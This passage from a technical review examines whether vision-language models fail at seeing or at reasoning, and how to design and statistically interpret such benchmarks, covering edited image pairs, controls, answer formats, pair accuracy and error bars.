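The strongest models don't fit neatly into either category. From the pictures alone, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.886 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.904, but the researchers didn't run the repairs on them. When the prompt left out the three properties and the rule that only one matters, their scores fell to 0.714 and 0.748. Part of this drop comes from the vaguer task, since without that rule the concept could be a combination of properties. The rest suggests a third skill, knowing which properties to compare, that is separate from seeing them or drawing conclusions from them.

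A second set of puzzles used photographs of 297 species formally described since 2025. The model had to tell a new species from its relatives, which were either distant, such as a frog from a turtle and an anglerfish, or members of the same genus. To improve the reasoning, the researchers had the model propose candidate features, check each one against every picture in a separate step, and apply the best. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 0.961 to 0.992 on the most distant relatives, but only from 0.722 to 0.723 on members of the same genus. Better-organised reasoning seems to help little when the deciding detail is a slight difference in shape or markings, though such details also often lack names, which makes them hard to reason about in words.

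### When correct text makes the score worse

Replacing pictures with correct descriptions of their attributes lowered the scores of two models. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 0.530 to 0.460, and Gemma 4 12B fell from 0.610 to 0.553. The replacement must therefore do more than repair the model's perception, since that alone could never lower the score.

One likely reason is that pictures allow a shortcut. A CLIP encoder scored 0.608 just by checking whether the new picture looked more like the example than like the counterexamples, without reasoning about rules. Replacing the pictures with lists of words removes most of that resemblance. Some models may also be unfamiliar with solving puzzles from lists of labels.

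A model that handles such lists badly loses points in the table's "correct attributes" column, but the program in the next column doesn't have that problem, so the comparison makes reasoning look like a larger bottleneck than it is. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the program treats every reading as certain. One misread texture can leave it unable to find an answer, so it has to guess. A reasoner that allowed for misreadings would probably do better, so the program's column understates how much better reasoning could help. Ogata and colleagues add that a model's choices from a list may not match what it relies on when it judges the pictures directly.

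### Repairs on ordinary benchmarks

Most benchmarks don't list the true attributes of their images, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, used two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as imperfect stand-ins. They collected the questions that a weaker model got wrong on each of 17 benchmarks. To correct perception, a stronger model described the image without knowing the question, and the weaker model tried again with that description. To correct reasoning, the weaker model wrote the description and the stronger model answered from it. The share of errors fixed by each correction estimates the room for improvement in that step.

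The results differed between models even on the same benchmark. On MME, a general test of VLMs, better reasoning corrected more errors for two Qwen models, better descriptions corrected far more for Gemma-3-27B, and the two helped Llama 4 Scout about equally. A benchmark's reputation was also a poor guide to which step was weak. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with figures, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning for all four models. Wang, Huang and colleagues make a similar argument in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* about ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a pure test of reasoning.

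These estimates lean towards perception because the perception repair gets four chances to correct an error, while the reasoning repair gets two. In the perception repair, the weaker model tries each question using descriptions from two stronger models, both with and without the image. With four answer options, random guessing would succeed at least once 68% of the time in four tries and 44% of the time in two.

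Descriptions written without the question may also omit details needed to answer it. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each model answer from its own description, which lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. The small drop is reassuring for these benchmarks, but many of their questions depend on the gist of the image. A general description of a desk is much less likely to include a detail such as which side a mug's handle is on.

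Their training results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 30.3% to 37.1% on a set of maths problems with diagrams, but only from 24.8% to 25.7% on a test of basic perception. Models gained less from this training on benchmarks where better descriptions could correct more of their errors.

### Tests of seeing alone

That perception test was *PerceptionBench*, which researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Each of its 3,000 questions targets one basic visual skill, chosen from the ways models fail on other benchmarks. None of the 16 models they tested scored above 60%. A test like this needs no repair because it leaves little to reason about, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a failure to see.

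*HumanSightBench* uses the same approach with stricter checks. Besides testing each question on people, Su and colleagues required clear wording and a single correct answer that was supported by the image alone and couldn't be worked out from the text. GPT-6 Astra led the eight models on many of the 21 skills. It correctly answered 84.0% of the questions about following a line through a tangle and 79.7% of those about mirror images.

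The eight models scored lowest on counting, averaging 16.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% when allowed three attempts, so its single-attempt rate must lie between about 10%, if the attempts were independent, and 27.5%, if it always gave the same answer. In an earlier round of tests, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of eight models in any attempt.

Even here, it is hard to tell whether the models fail to see. One question asks how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Perhaps it couldn't tell the colours apart, but the wide spread could also mean that it saw the rings and couldn't reliably keep track of them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't isolate perception as the cause of an error. A model could also misread the task or reason badly, and the AI judge that marks the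 answers could be wrong.

The opposite problem, a correct answer based on faulty perception, doesn't show up in the score. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, collected 150 IQ-test-style puzzles and read the written reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model they tested. It solved 41% of the puzzles. It misperceived something in the picture in 29.0% of its correct solutions, and only 54.8% of those solutions were free of errors of any kind.

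The percentages work out to about 62 correct answers, 18 of them with a perception error, so the true rate could easily be six points higher or lower. A model can get the right answer after misjudging a detail that doesn't matter, or by guessing. Its written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached the answer. In any of these cases, accuracy on reasoning questions overstates how well the model sees.

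Kanade and Ganu then built a separate benchmark of 2,612 questions about simple drawn or rendered scenes, testing skills such as matching shapes or completing a partly erased outline. In the final version (Kanade and Ganu, 2026), people scored 95.83%, while the best of eleven models averaged below 50%. Those models are now old, but the effect of difficulty is still informative. In matching shapes despite small distortions, the commercial models trailed people by 12 points on questions that people rated easy and 45 on those they rated hard.

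### Reading correctly and answering badly

The best evidence against blaming perception comes from pictures of text. When a model is given the same maths problems as ordinary text and as images of that text, any difference in score must come from the format. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking*. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K as text and 30.71% as images.

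When the model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcription, it scored 94.77%, so it wasn't misreading the images. The difference was in how it answered. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, so from an image it usually gave a number without any working.

To test whether the missing working explained the loss, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions it had produced from text, paired with the images. Its score on images rose to 92.72%, even though they left the vision encoder unchanged and the training provided no new information about how to read the images. But when they trained only the vision encoder and left the language model unchanged, the score still reached 85.29%. Raising the score by training one part of a model therefore doesn't prove that the fault was in that part.

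The loss from using images instead of text varied widely. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did about as well on GSM8K images as on text. Changing the font shifted scores by up to 38 points. On pages from real scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images than with text, perhaps because such pages are common in their training data.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, found a smaller loss that longer answers don't seem to remove. They instructed the models to reason and used harder competition problems from MATH-500. The same Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% from text, 70.9% from images and 76.4% from its own transcriptions. They report that differences in answer length don't explain the gap. They suggest that the image vectors carry the right content but don't trigger the reasoning that the same words would as text, which they call a reasoning-access gap.

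The paper reports that 92.36% of the model's wrong answers came after a correct transcription. This figure is less informative than it seems. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so nearly all its answers, right or wrong, followed a correct transcription. Misreading did hurt accuracy, since the model got 11 of the 16 misread problems wrong, compared with 27% of the others. The model would also have missed about 122 problems even as text, so only around 22 of its 144 errors are due to the image format. The result for transcribed text is better evidence because it shows directly that the model reads enough from the images to restore its score.

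Newer models still lose some accuracy when a problem is shown as an image instead of text. Gemma 4 31B scored 96.7% on MATH-500 from text and 94.0% from images. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 76.1% to 66.0%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% to 77.8%. Lau and colleagues also built a training method, TIGER, which collects problems that a model solves as text but not as an image and rewards the model for solving the image versions. Although the training images contained only text, the models also improved on charts, geometric diagrams and questions about physical space, so some of their errors on those tests must have come from failing to use what they already saw.

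How far this applies to fine-grained perception is less clear. A model can write down everything that matters on a page of text, but nobody can transcribe a squiggle or a slightly different shade of glaze that way. Kanade and Ganu found that step-by-step reasoning can make complex visual tasks harder, because it replaces the image with an incomplete description. Longer reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-235B spot changes on web pages, but the model still missed four in five of them. Too little reasoning may explain some of these failures, but most seem to have another cause.

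### Letting another model label the errors

Repairs take work, so many papers instead have a strong model read each wrong answer and label its cause. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which gives the strong model the question, the tested model's answer and the correct answer, and tells it to decide whether the tested model's answer contains a perception error and, if so, what type.

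*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such labels are. It used 1,997 written solutions to problems with images, each containing one error that GPT-5 had planted and people had checked. The error was a misperception, a wrong piece of knowledge, a misunderstanding of the question or a faulty inference. The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the type in 66.65% of cases, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts and 23% for random guessing. Real errors are probably harder to label, because the researchers discarded any planted error that could plausibly belong to more than one type.

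Random labelling mistakes can pull the measured split between perception and reasoning errors towards even. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 errors come from seeing and 70 from reasoning, and a labeller gets each kind right two thirds of the time. It would label 20 of the 30 correctly and mislabel about 23 of the 70, so it would report about 43 perception errors instead of 30.

A labelling model may also make systematic mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that models diagnosed errors better on problems they could solve themselves. A labelling model that can't see the fifth leg on a dog is unlikely to notice that another model missed it.

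*VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, uses a more careful procedure in which the model describes each puzzle before solving it. GPT-5.2 then compares the description with a human-verified one, so it doesn't have to interpret the image alone. But a correct description doesn't prove that the model relied on it, and a reasoning model may have worked out its answer before writing the description. The paper therefore treats its labels as clues to what caused an error, not as proof.

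Some disagreements are about definitions, which better labelling can't resolve. *From Seeing to Thinking* classifies miscounting objects as a perception error, but *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a similar mistake as a reasoning failure. That paper gave a model the ideal crop for every question, chosen by people, and accuracy was still only 68.0%. The model made the counting mistake on a crop that clearly showed four orange structures, of which it counted three. Current models score lowest on counting in *HumanSightBench*, so how miscounts are classified could alone decide which step looks weaker.

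## How to design and interpret these tests

Many disagreements about these failures arise because tests changed two things at once, left out a control, or compared a score with the wrong chance level. Testers can avoid much of this by first deciding what they want to claim, because each claim needs a different test and a model may pass one and fail the others. Claiming that a model can tell which side a mug's handle is on requires one question about each version of the photograph. Claiming that it will notice when the handle moves requires showing both photographs together and asking an open question. Claiming that it can find the right mug on a shelf requires a pool of candidates.

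### Making the edit

When an image can be generated from code, as with web pages, charts and mazes, the best way to edit it is to change the code. The tester then knows exactly what changed and can vary the size of the change in steps, but the images may look artificial. For DiffSpot, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real web pages as self-contained code, and kept only pages whose new screenshots resembled the originals. Three VLMs rated the originals and the copies separately and gave them similar scores for realism.

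Editing photographs usually requires an image generator, which can alter more than the tester asked for. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs for *WorldFact-Bench* so that each one contradicts a known fact, for example by changing a letter on a keyboard. They made 1,950 edited pairs and kept 1,274 after removing failed edits, edits that changed too much else, and duplicates. Testers should plan to discard a similar share.

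Generators can also leave faint traces that reveal which image was edited. These matter little if the question is how many legs a dog has, but a lot if the question is whether something is wrong with the picture, or if a researcher trains a probe to separate originals from edits. Testers can check for traces with software built to detect manipulated images. *WorldFact-Bench* used four such detectors. For each one, the percentage of real images and the percentage of edited images it classified correctly added up to between 89 and 105. A detector that ignored the images would get 100, so these programs found few traces they recognised. A VLM could still pick up others. Testers can reduce this risk by making an irrelevant edit to the original with the same generator, so that both images go through the same process.

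With either method, a program should compare the two images pixel by pixel. DiffSpot's check requires some change inside the edited element's box and none outside it, so an edit that made one pixel slightly darker would pass. Requiring a minimum size or contrast for the change would exclude edits that nobody could see.

The change must also still be visible after the image is resized for the model. A 3840×2160 screenshot reaches older Claude models at 38% of its width, so a one-pixel shift becomes about a third of a pixel. The tester can apply the same resizing to both images, repeat the pixel comparison and ask a few people to answer from the shrunken versions. If they can't, the result reflects image size and is weak evidence about the model. Placing the edited object at several positions also helps, because a shift of a few pixels relative to the patch grid can change a model's answer.

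### Controls

A spot-the-difference test needs enough unchanged pairs to measure false reports. If a model reports no differences in any of 20 unchanged pairs, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no false reports on DiffSpot's 500 unchanged pairs, the upper limit would be 0.6%. DiffSpot made these pairs by drawing the same page twice, which may be the easiest case. In practice, two pictures of an unchanged object differ in lighting or compression, so some of the unchanged pairs should too.

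For questions about one image at a time, the equivalent control is an irrelevant edit of similar size, as in VisualFLIP. It works best alongside a repeat, in which the model answers the same question about the same image twice. GPT-5-mini changed 40% of its answers after irrelevant edits, and a repeat would show how much of that was random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar "null test", which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

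Human scores mean little without the viewing conditions. In VLMBias, people's accuracy at counting legs nearly halved when they had a fifth of a second instead of two seconds. For pairs of images, the layout matters too. Someone who flips between two aligned screenshots sees a one-pixel shift as movement, but would probably miss it with the screenshots side by side. A report should give the image size, time limit and layout. It should also score people the same way as models, because people's accuracy on single questions will be higher than a model's pair accuracy even if both perform equally well.

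Testers should also run the questions without the images. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) did this for DatBench, a cleaned collection of 33 existing test sets, using 27 open models with up to 10 billion parameters. Without the images, the models could answer over 70% of the samples in VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. For example, a model can correctly answer "white" when asked for the colour of a toilet without seeing the image. The 70% figure pools many models, so a typical single model probably answers fewer.

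How strict this filter should be depends on the question format. If 27 models each guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right. DatBench therefore sets a higher threshold for multiple-choice questions than for open questions, which it discards if even one model answers correctly without the image. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tests one model four times on each question without the image and rejects questions the model answers correctly too often. With four options, a model that guesses gets at least three of four attempts right about 5% of the time, so a cut-off of three correct answers would discard few sound questions.

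With edited pairs, the tester should apply the filter to the pair, not to each image. A model can easily answer "How many legs does this dog have?" for the normal dog without seeing the picture. The test depends on this, because it measures whether the model changes that answer for the edited dog. Pair accuracy already prevents this shortcut from earning credit, since a model that always gives the familiar answer solves no pairs.

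The answer key needs checking as well. DatBench flagged every question that all 27 models got wrong and asked GPT-5.2, which also saw the official answer, whether the question was sound. DatBench discarded 42% of the spatial reasoning questions, mostly because the images were too blurry or small to answer from. This procedure is risky for fine-grained tests because GPT-5.2 may call a question ambiguous when it can't see the detail either. People looking at the full-size images are a better check.

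### Choosing the answer format

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but can make a model look much more capable than it is. DatBench removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and used a language model to grade the free-form answers. Average accuracy across 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, and the model with the best multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 percentage points.

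Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this gap. With four options, correcting for guessing lowers 77.56% to about 70%. Most of the remaining 30 points must come from clues in the options, such as the kind of answer expected and which answers are implausible. Some may come from questions that are vague without their options, or from strict grading.

When a question needs its options, as in "Which of these pictures matches?", DatBench uses circular evaluation. The model answers the question once for every rotation of the options and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, a random guesser succeeds on one in 256 questions instead of one in four, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero instead of 25%.

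Answer pooling makes guessing harder without any new questions. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, take several questions about the same image, video or topic, put all their options into one list and ask the model to assign an answer to each question. With $N$ questions and $M$ pooled options, each used at most once, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is

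$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}.$$

If three questions with four options each share a single pool of 12 options, and each option can be used only once, the chance of guessing all three answers correctly is 1 in 1,320, compared with 1 in 64 when the model answers them separately. Ruling out options also helps less, because an option that is clearly wrong for its own question may be plausible for another.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, pooling lowered the accuracy of all nine vision models by 6 to 18 points. It also changed the ranking, because some models had gained more from elimination than others, and InternVL3-8B fell from fourth place to last. The longer prompt probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers kept the pool the same size but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated questions, seven of the nine models did at least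 as well as in the ordinary format.

Pooling requires each question to have only one correct answer in the list, and Eltahir and colleagues relied on models to check this. Pooling also doesn't ensure that the model uses the image. Without the images, the tested models kept almost two thirds of their MMMU-Pro accuracy in both formats, although the benchmark's makers had removed questions that text-only models could answer.

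The researchers also deleted the correct answers to some questions and allowed the models to answer "none". On a set of medical questions with images, the nine vision models still chose an answer for 96% to 100% of the questions with no correct answer left. In a similar test on reading comprehension, eleven text models answered fewer of the questions that had no correct answer when every question listed "none of these" as an option, but ten of them also rejected more questions that did have a correct answer. A test that lists "no difference" as an option therefore can't be compared directly with one that only mentions it in the instructions. Both kinds of test should include cases where "no difference" is correct. VDiff-Bench has none.

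A spot-the-difference test is most informative when it uses the same image pairs twice, first with an open question and then, in a new conversation, with answer options. The gap between the two scores, after correcting for guessing, shows how much the model depends on being told where to look.

### Building candidate pools

A pool test has two settings, the number of candidates and their similarity to the target, and the tester should change one at a time. Suppose the targets are 200 computer-drawn mugs with ten recorded properties each. For every target, the tester draws 31 distractors that differ from it in one property, 31 that differ in two and 31 that differ in four. Comparing the three sets at a fixed size, such as eight candidates, shows the effect of similarity. Growing one set from 4 to 8, 16 and 32 candidates shows the effect of size. Each larger pool should contain the smaller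 ones, so that the only difference is the added candidates.

Wang and Mahjoubfar changed both settings together in AMIGO, and their procedure also changed the targets. They kept a dress as a target only if more than five others passed the similarity threshold. At the strictest threshold, only 587 galleries qualified, compared with at least 1,000 at each of the others. The scores at different thresholds therefore come from different sets of dresses, and dresses with many near-twins are probably unusual in other ways. Testers can avoid this by using only targets that have enough distractors at every level of similarity.

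The tester should place the target equally often in each position and check that the question fits only the target. Chance accuracy falls from 25% with four candidates to about 3% with 32, so the tester should report each score with its chance level or correct it for guessing. It also helps to test the model on the target's description with only the target and one distractor. If the model does well on these pairs but badly with 32 candidates, the larger pool may be confusing it, although small errors also add up over 31 comparisons. Recording which distractor the model chose shows which property it confused.

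### What pair accuracy should be compared with

Pair accuracy cannot exceed accuracy per image, and part of the gap is arithmetic. Let $a_o$ be a model's accuracy on the original images and $a_e$ its accuracy on the edited ones. If its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right in a share $a_o a_e$ of pairs. A model that is right half the time on each would then solve a quarter of the pairs, and we would learn nothing new about it from this low score.

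The table compares this baseline with Zhu and colleagues' VisualFLIP results. They report the average accuracy over both images, so the baseline here is the square of that average. If a model did better on one side of the pairs than on the other, the true baseline would be slightly lower. The last column shows how often a model gave both images the same answer when it got exactly one right.

| Model | Accuracy per image (%) | Pair accuracy if errors were independent (%) | Observed pair accuracy (%) | Correlation φ | Answer repeated (%) |
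|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5 | 77 | 81.2 | 0.42 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4 | 71 | 78.6 | 0.56 | 45 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 65.0 | 42 | 51.0 | 0.38 | 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0 | 40 | 45.3 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8 | 30 | 41.6 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.4 | 24 | 26.5 | 0.08 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 22 | 23.3 | 0.05 | 76 |

Qwen3-VL-235B's drop from 49.4% to 26.5% looks dramatic, but independent errors predict about 24%. MiMo-v2.5 beats its baseline by 9 points.

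One reason to beat the baseline is that some pairs are easier than others. Suppose MiMo had a 95% chance on each image in half of the pairs and a 35% chance in the other half. Its accuracy per image would be 65%, but its pair accuracy would be the average of 0.95² and 0.35², which is 51%, even if its errors within each pair were independent. In general, if $p$ is the chance of success on each image of a given pair, then

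$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = (\mathbb{E}[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p),$$

so any unevenness in difficulty raises pair accuracy above the square of the average. A result above the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model compares evidence carefully.

Repeated answers have the opposite effect, because a model that gives the same answer twice never solves the pair. For Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o, which repeat themselves most, the two effects seem to nearly cancel. Their pair accuracy is close to the baseline even though their errors are far from independent.

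The correlation φ puts this on a common scale. If $P$ is the observed pair accuracy,

$$\varphi = \frac{P - a_o a_e}{\sqrt{a_o(1-a_o)\,a_e(1-a_e)}}.$$

It is zero when errors are independent and positive when the model tends to get both images right or both wrong.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, argue that pair accuracy adds almost no information beyond the separate accuracies on the original and edited items. They recommend reporting it next to the independence baseline $a_o a_e$, the product of those two accuracies. They tested four language models on pairs of texts with small edits, some about hate speech and some from film reviews. Pair accuracy was always within 0.008 of the baseline. One model, for example, scored 0.955 on the original reviews and 0.920 on the edited ones, so the baseline was 0.879, and its pair accuracy was 0.877.

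But at such high accuracy there is little room for any other result. Even if the model's errors never fell on the same pair, it would get both texts right in 0.955 + 0.920 − 1 = 0.875 of cases. MiMo's pair accuracy could have been anywhere from 30% to 65%, so the finding doesn't carry over to models that often fail. The baseline comparison can hide a pattern. On one set of hate speech pairs in Wang and Song's own data, a model's pair accuracy was only 0.007 above the baseline, yet φ was 0.55, because the model missed the same statements in both plain and misspelled forms.

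*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) addresses the same problem with relative consistency, a measure of how a model's pair accuracy ranks among the values possible for a model with the same accuracy per image. Relative consistency reaches 100% when pair accuracy is as high as the accuracy per image allows.

### Counting four outcomes

A single pair score also hides how a model fails. In *WorldFact-Bench*, the model sees one image at a time and decides whether its content is real or fake. Chen and colleagues sort each pair into four outcomes, which follow from three published numbers. If $R$ is the accuracy on real images, $F$ the accuracy on fake ones and $P$ the pair accuracy, the shares are

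$$\text{both right} = P, \quad \text{both called real} = R - P, \quad \text{both called fake} = F - P, \quad \text{both wrong} = 1 - R - F + P.$$

The next table gives these shares in percent for four models, three of which were also tested with web search.

| Model | Both right | Both called real | Both called fake | Both wrong | Both right minus both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.2 | 62.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
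| Kimi K2.6 | 12.9 | 76.3 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2.6, with search | 26.9 | 71.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1 | 78.2 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with search | 14.8 | 61.9 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, with search | 10.1 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 14.6 | −4.5 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, helps detect guessing. A model that guesses gets both images right as often as it gets both wrong, however strongly it prefers one label, so the expected difference between the two rates is zero. By this measure, InternVL3.5-8B could not tell real from fake at all, although it solved 8.9% of pairs.

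The column also changes how to interpret the search results. Chen and colleagues report that search improved pair accuracy for all three models, but only Kimi K2.6 got better at distinguishing the images. For the two smaller models, search made the answers more varied, which increased the number of pairs with both answers right and increased the number with both wrong by at least as much.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a slightly different split: both answers right, the original image's answer given twice, the edited image's answer given twice, and everything else, with blank answers counted separately. Reporting the two kinds of repeated answer separately helps to detect a prior.

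### Error bars and repeated runs

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 50% on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. DiffSpot has 100 pairs for each combination of property and size, so a difference of a few points between two such scores means little. It tests 13 models on 39 combinations, which gives 507 scores. Even if every 95% error bar is accurate, about 25 of them will miss the true value.

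The formula also assumes that the items are independent. In CompoSET, 1,776 pairs come from only 80 scenes, and a model that misreads one scene may fail many of its pairs. If each scene has $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 22 items per scene and a correlation of 0.2 between items in the same scene, the standard error is 2.3 times what it would be if the items were independent. A simple remedy is to draw 80 scenes at random with repeats allowed, recompute the score, do this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when a test samples several answers to each question.

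Two models are easier to compare if both answer the same items, because only the items where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose two models each take VisualFLIP's 687 pairs and both score around 50%. Model A solves 40 pairs that B misses, and B solves 20 that A misses, so A leads by 2.9 points. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the lead could be chance. If we compare the results pair by pair, the standard error is about 1.1 points, which makes the lead fairly convincing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores, which requires saving each model's result on every item.

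Running the test several times measures a different source of error, the randomness in the model's answers. *evalci* warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Repeats can't make up for a small test, though, because a hundred runs on 100 items give a precise score for those items but leave uncertainty about other items. Repeats also help diagnose errors. If there are 13 shapes, a model that counts 12 every time has a different problem from one that answers 11, 13 and 14.

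The test itself adds some variation to scores. When Eltahir and colleagues rebuilt their pools with a different random seed, scores moved by up to 3 points, so they ignored smaller differences. In DiffSpot, changing the model that graded the answers shifted average accuracy by up to 1.6 points, more than the 0.6-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but only because one grader marked all of them each time. The program that extracts answers can also affect scores. In VisualFLIP, if a model ran out of output space, Zhu and colleagues accepted only an explicitly marked answer, because the program might otherwise have taken a number from the unfinished reasoning.

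### What each result permits

The table assumes that the sample is large enough for the pattern to be real and that the edits passed the checks above.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open or rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right in most pairs, and irrelevant edits rarely change the answer | The model uses this detail, at this size and for this question | Whether it would notice the change without a hint |
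| The familiar answer for both versions, but the same kind of edit solved on an unfamiliar object | A prior contributes to the error | Rules out a general inability to see such edits, but not weak evidence in this picture |
| The same wrong answer twice, even on an unfamiliar object | The model can't do this task reliably | Whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model didn't use it |
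| Wrong on the whole image, right on an enlarged crop | Small size or clutter caused the error | Whether the original vectors contained the detail |
| Answers change about as often after irrelevant edits as after relevant ones | The answers are unstable | Gives no evidence that the model follows the relevant detail |
| Pair accuracy close to $a_o a_e$ | Pair accuracy adds little to the accuracy per image | Whether errors are independent, since uneven difficulty and repeated answers can cancel out |
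| Both right about as often as both wrong on a two-answer question | The model can't tell the versions apart | Rules out reading its pair accuracy as partial skill |
| Accuracy per image equally high without the images | The score doesn't measure vision for that model | Whether the model could use the images on other questions |
| Many real changes found, and many false reports | The model readily reports changes | Whether it perceives more than a cautious model |
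| Few real changes found, and no false reports | The model rarely reports changes | Whether it missed them or had too high a threshold for reporting them |
| High score with options, low score on the same pairs without them | The model can check a change that the options describe | Rules out a claim that it reliably finds such changes unaided |
| Score falls as distractors become more similar, with pool size fixed | The model has trouble with the properties that separate them | Rules out pool size as the cause of the fall |
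| Score falls as the pool grows, with similarity fixed | More candidates create more errors | Whether small errors add up or the model loses track, unless single comparisons were also tested |
| Correct descriptions raise the score more than perfect reasoning does | Perception is the larger bottleneck for this model and task | Whether the fault lies in the encoder, and what limits other models |
| One model leads by less than two paired standard errors | No reliable ranking | Whether the two are equally good, which takes a larger test |
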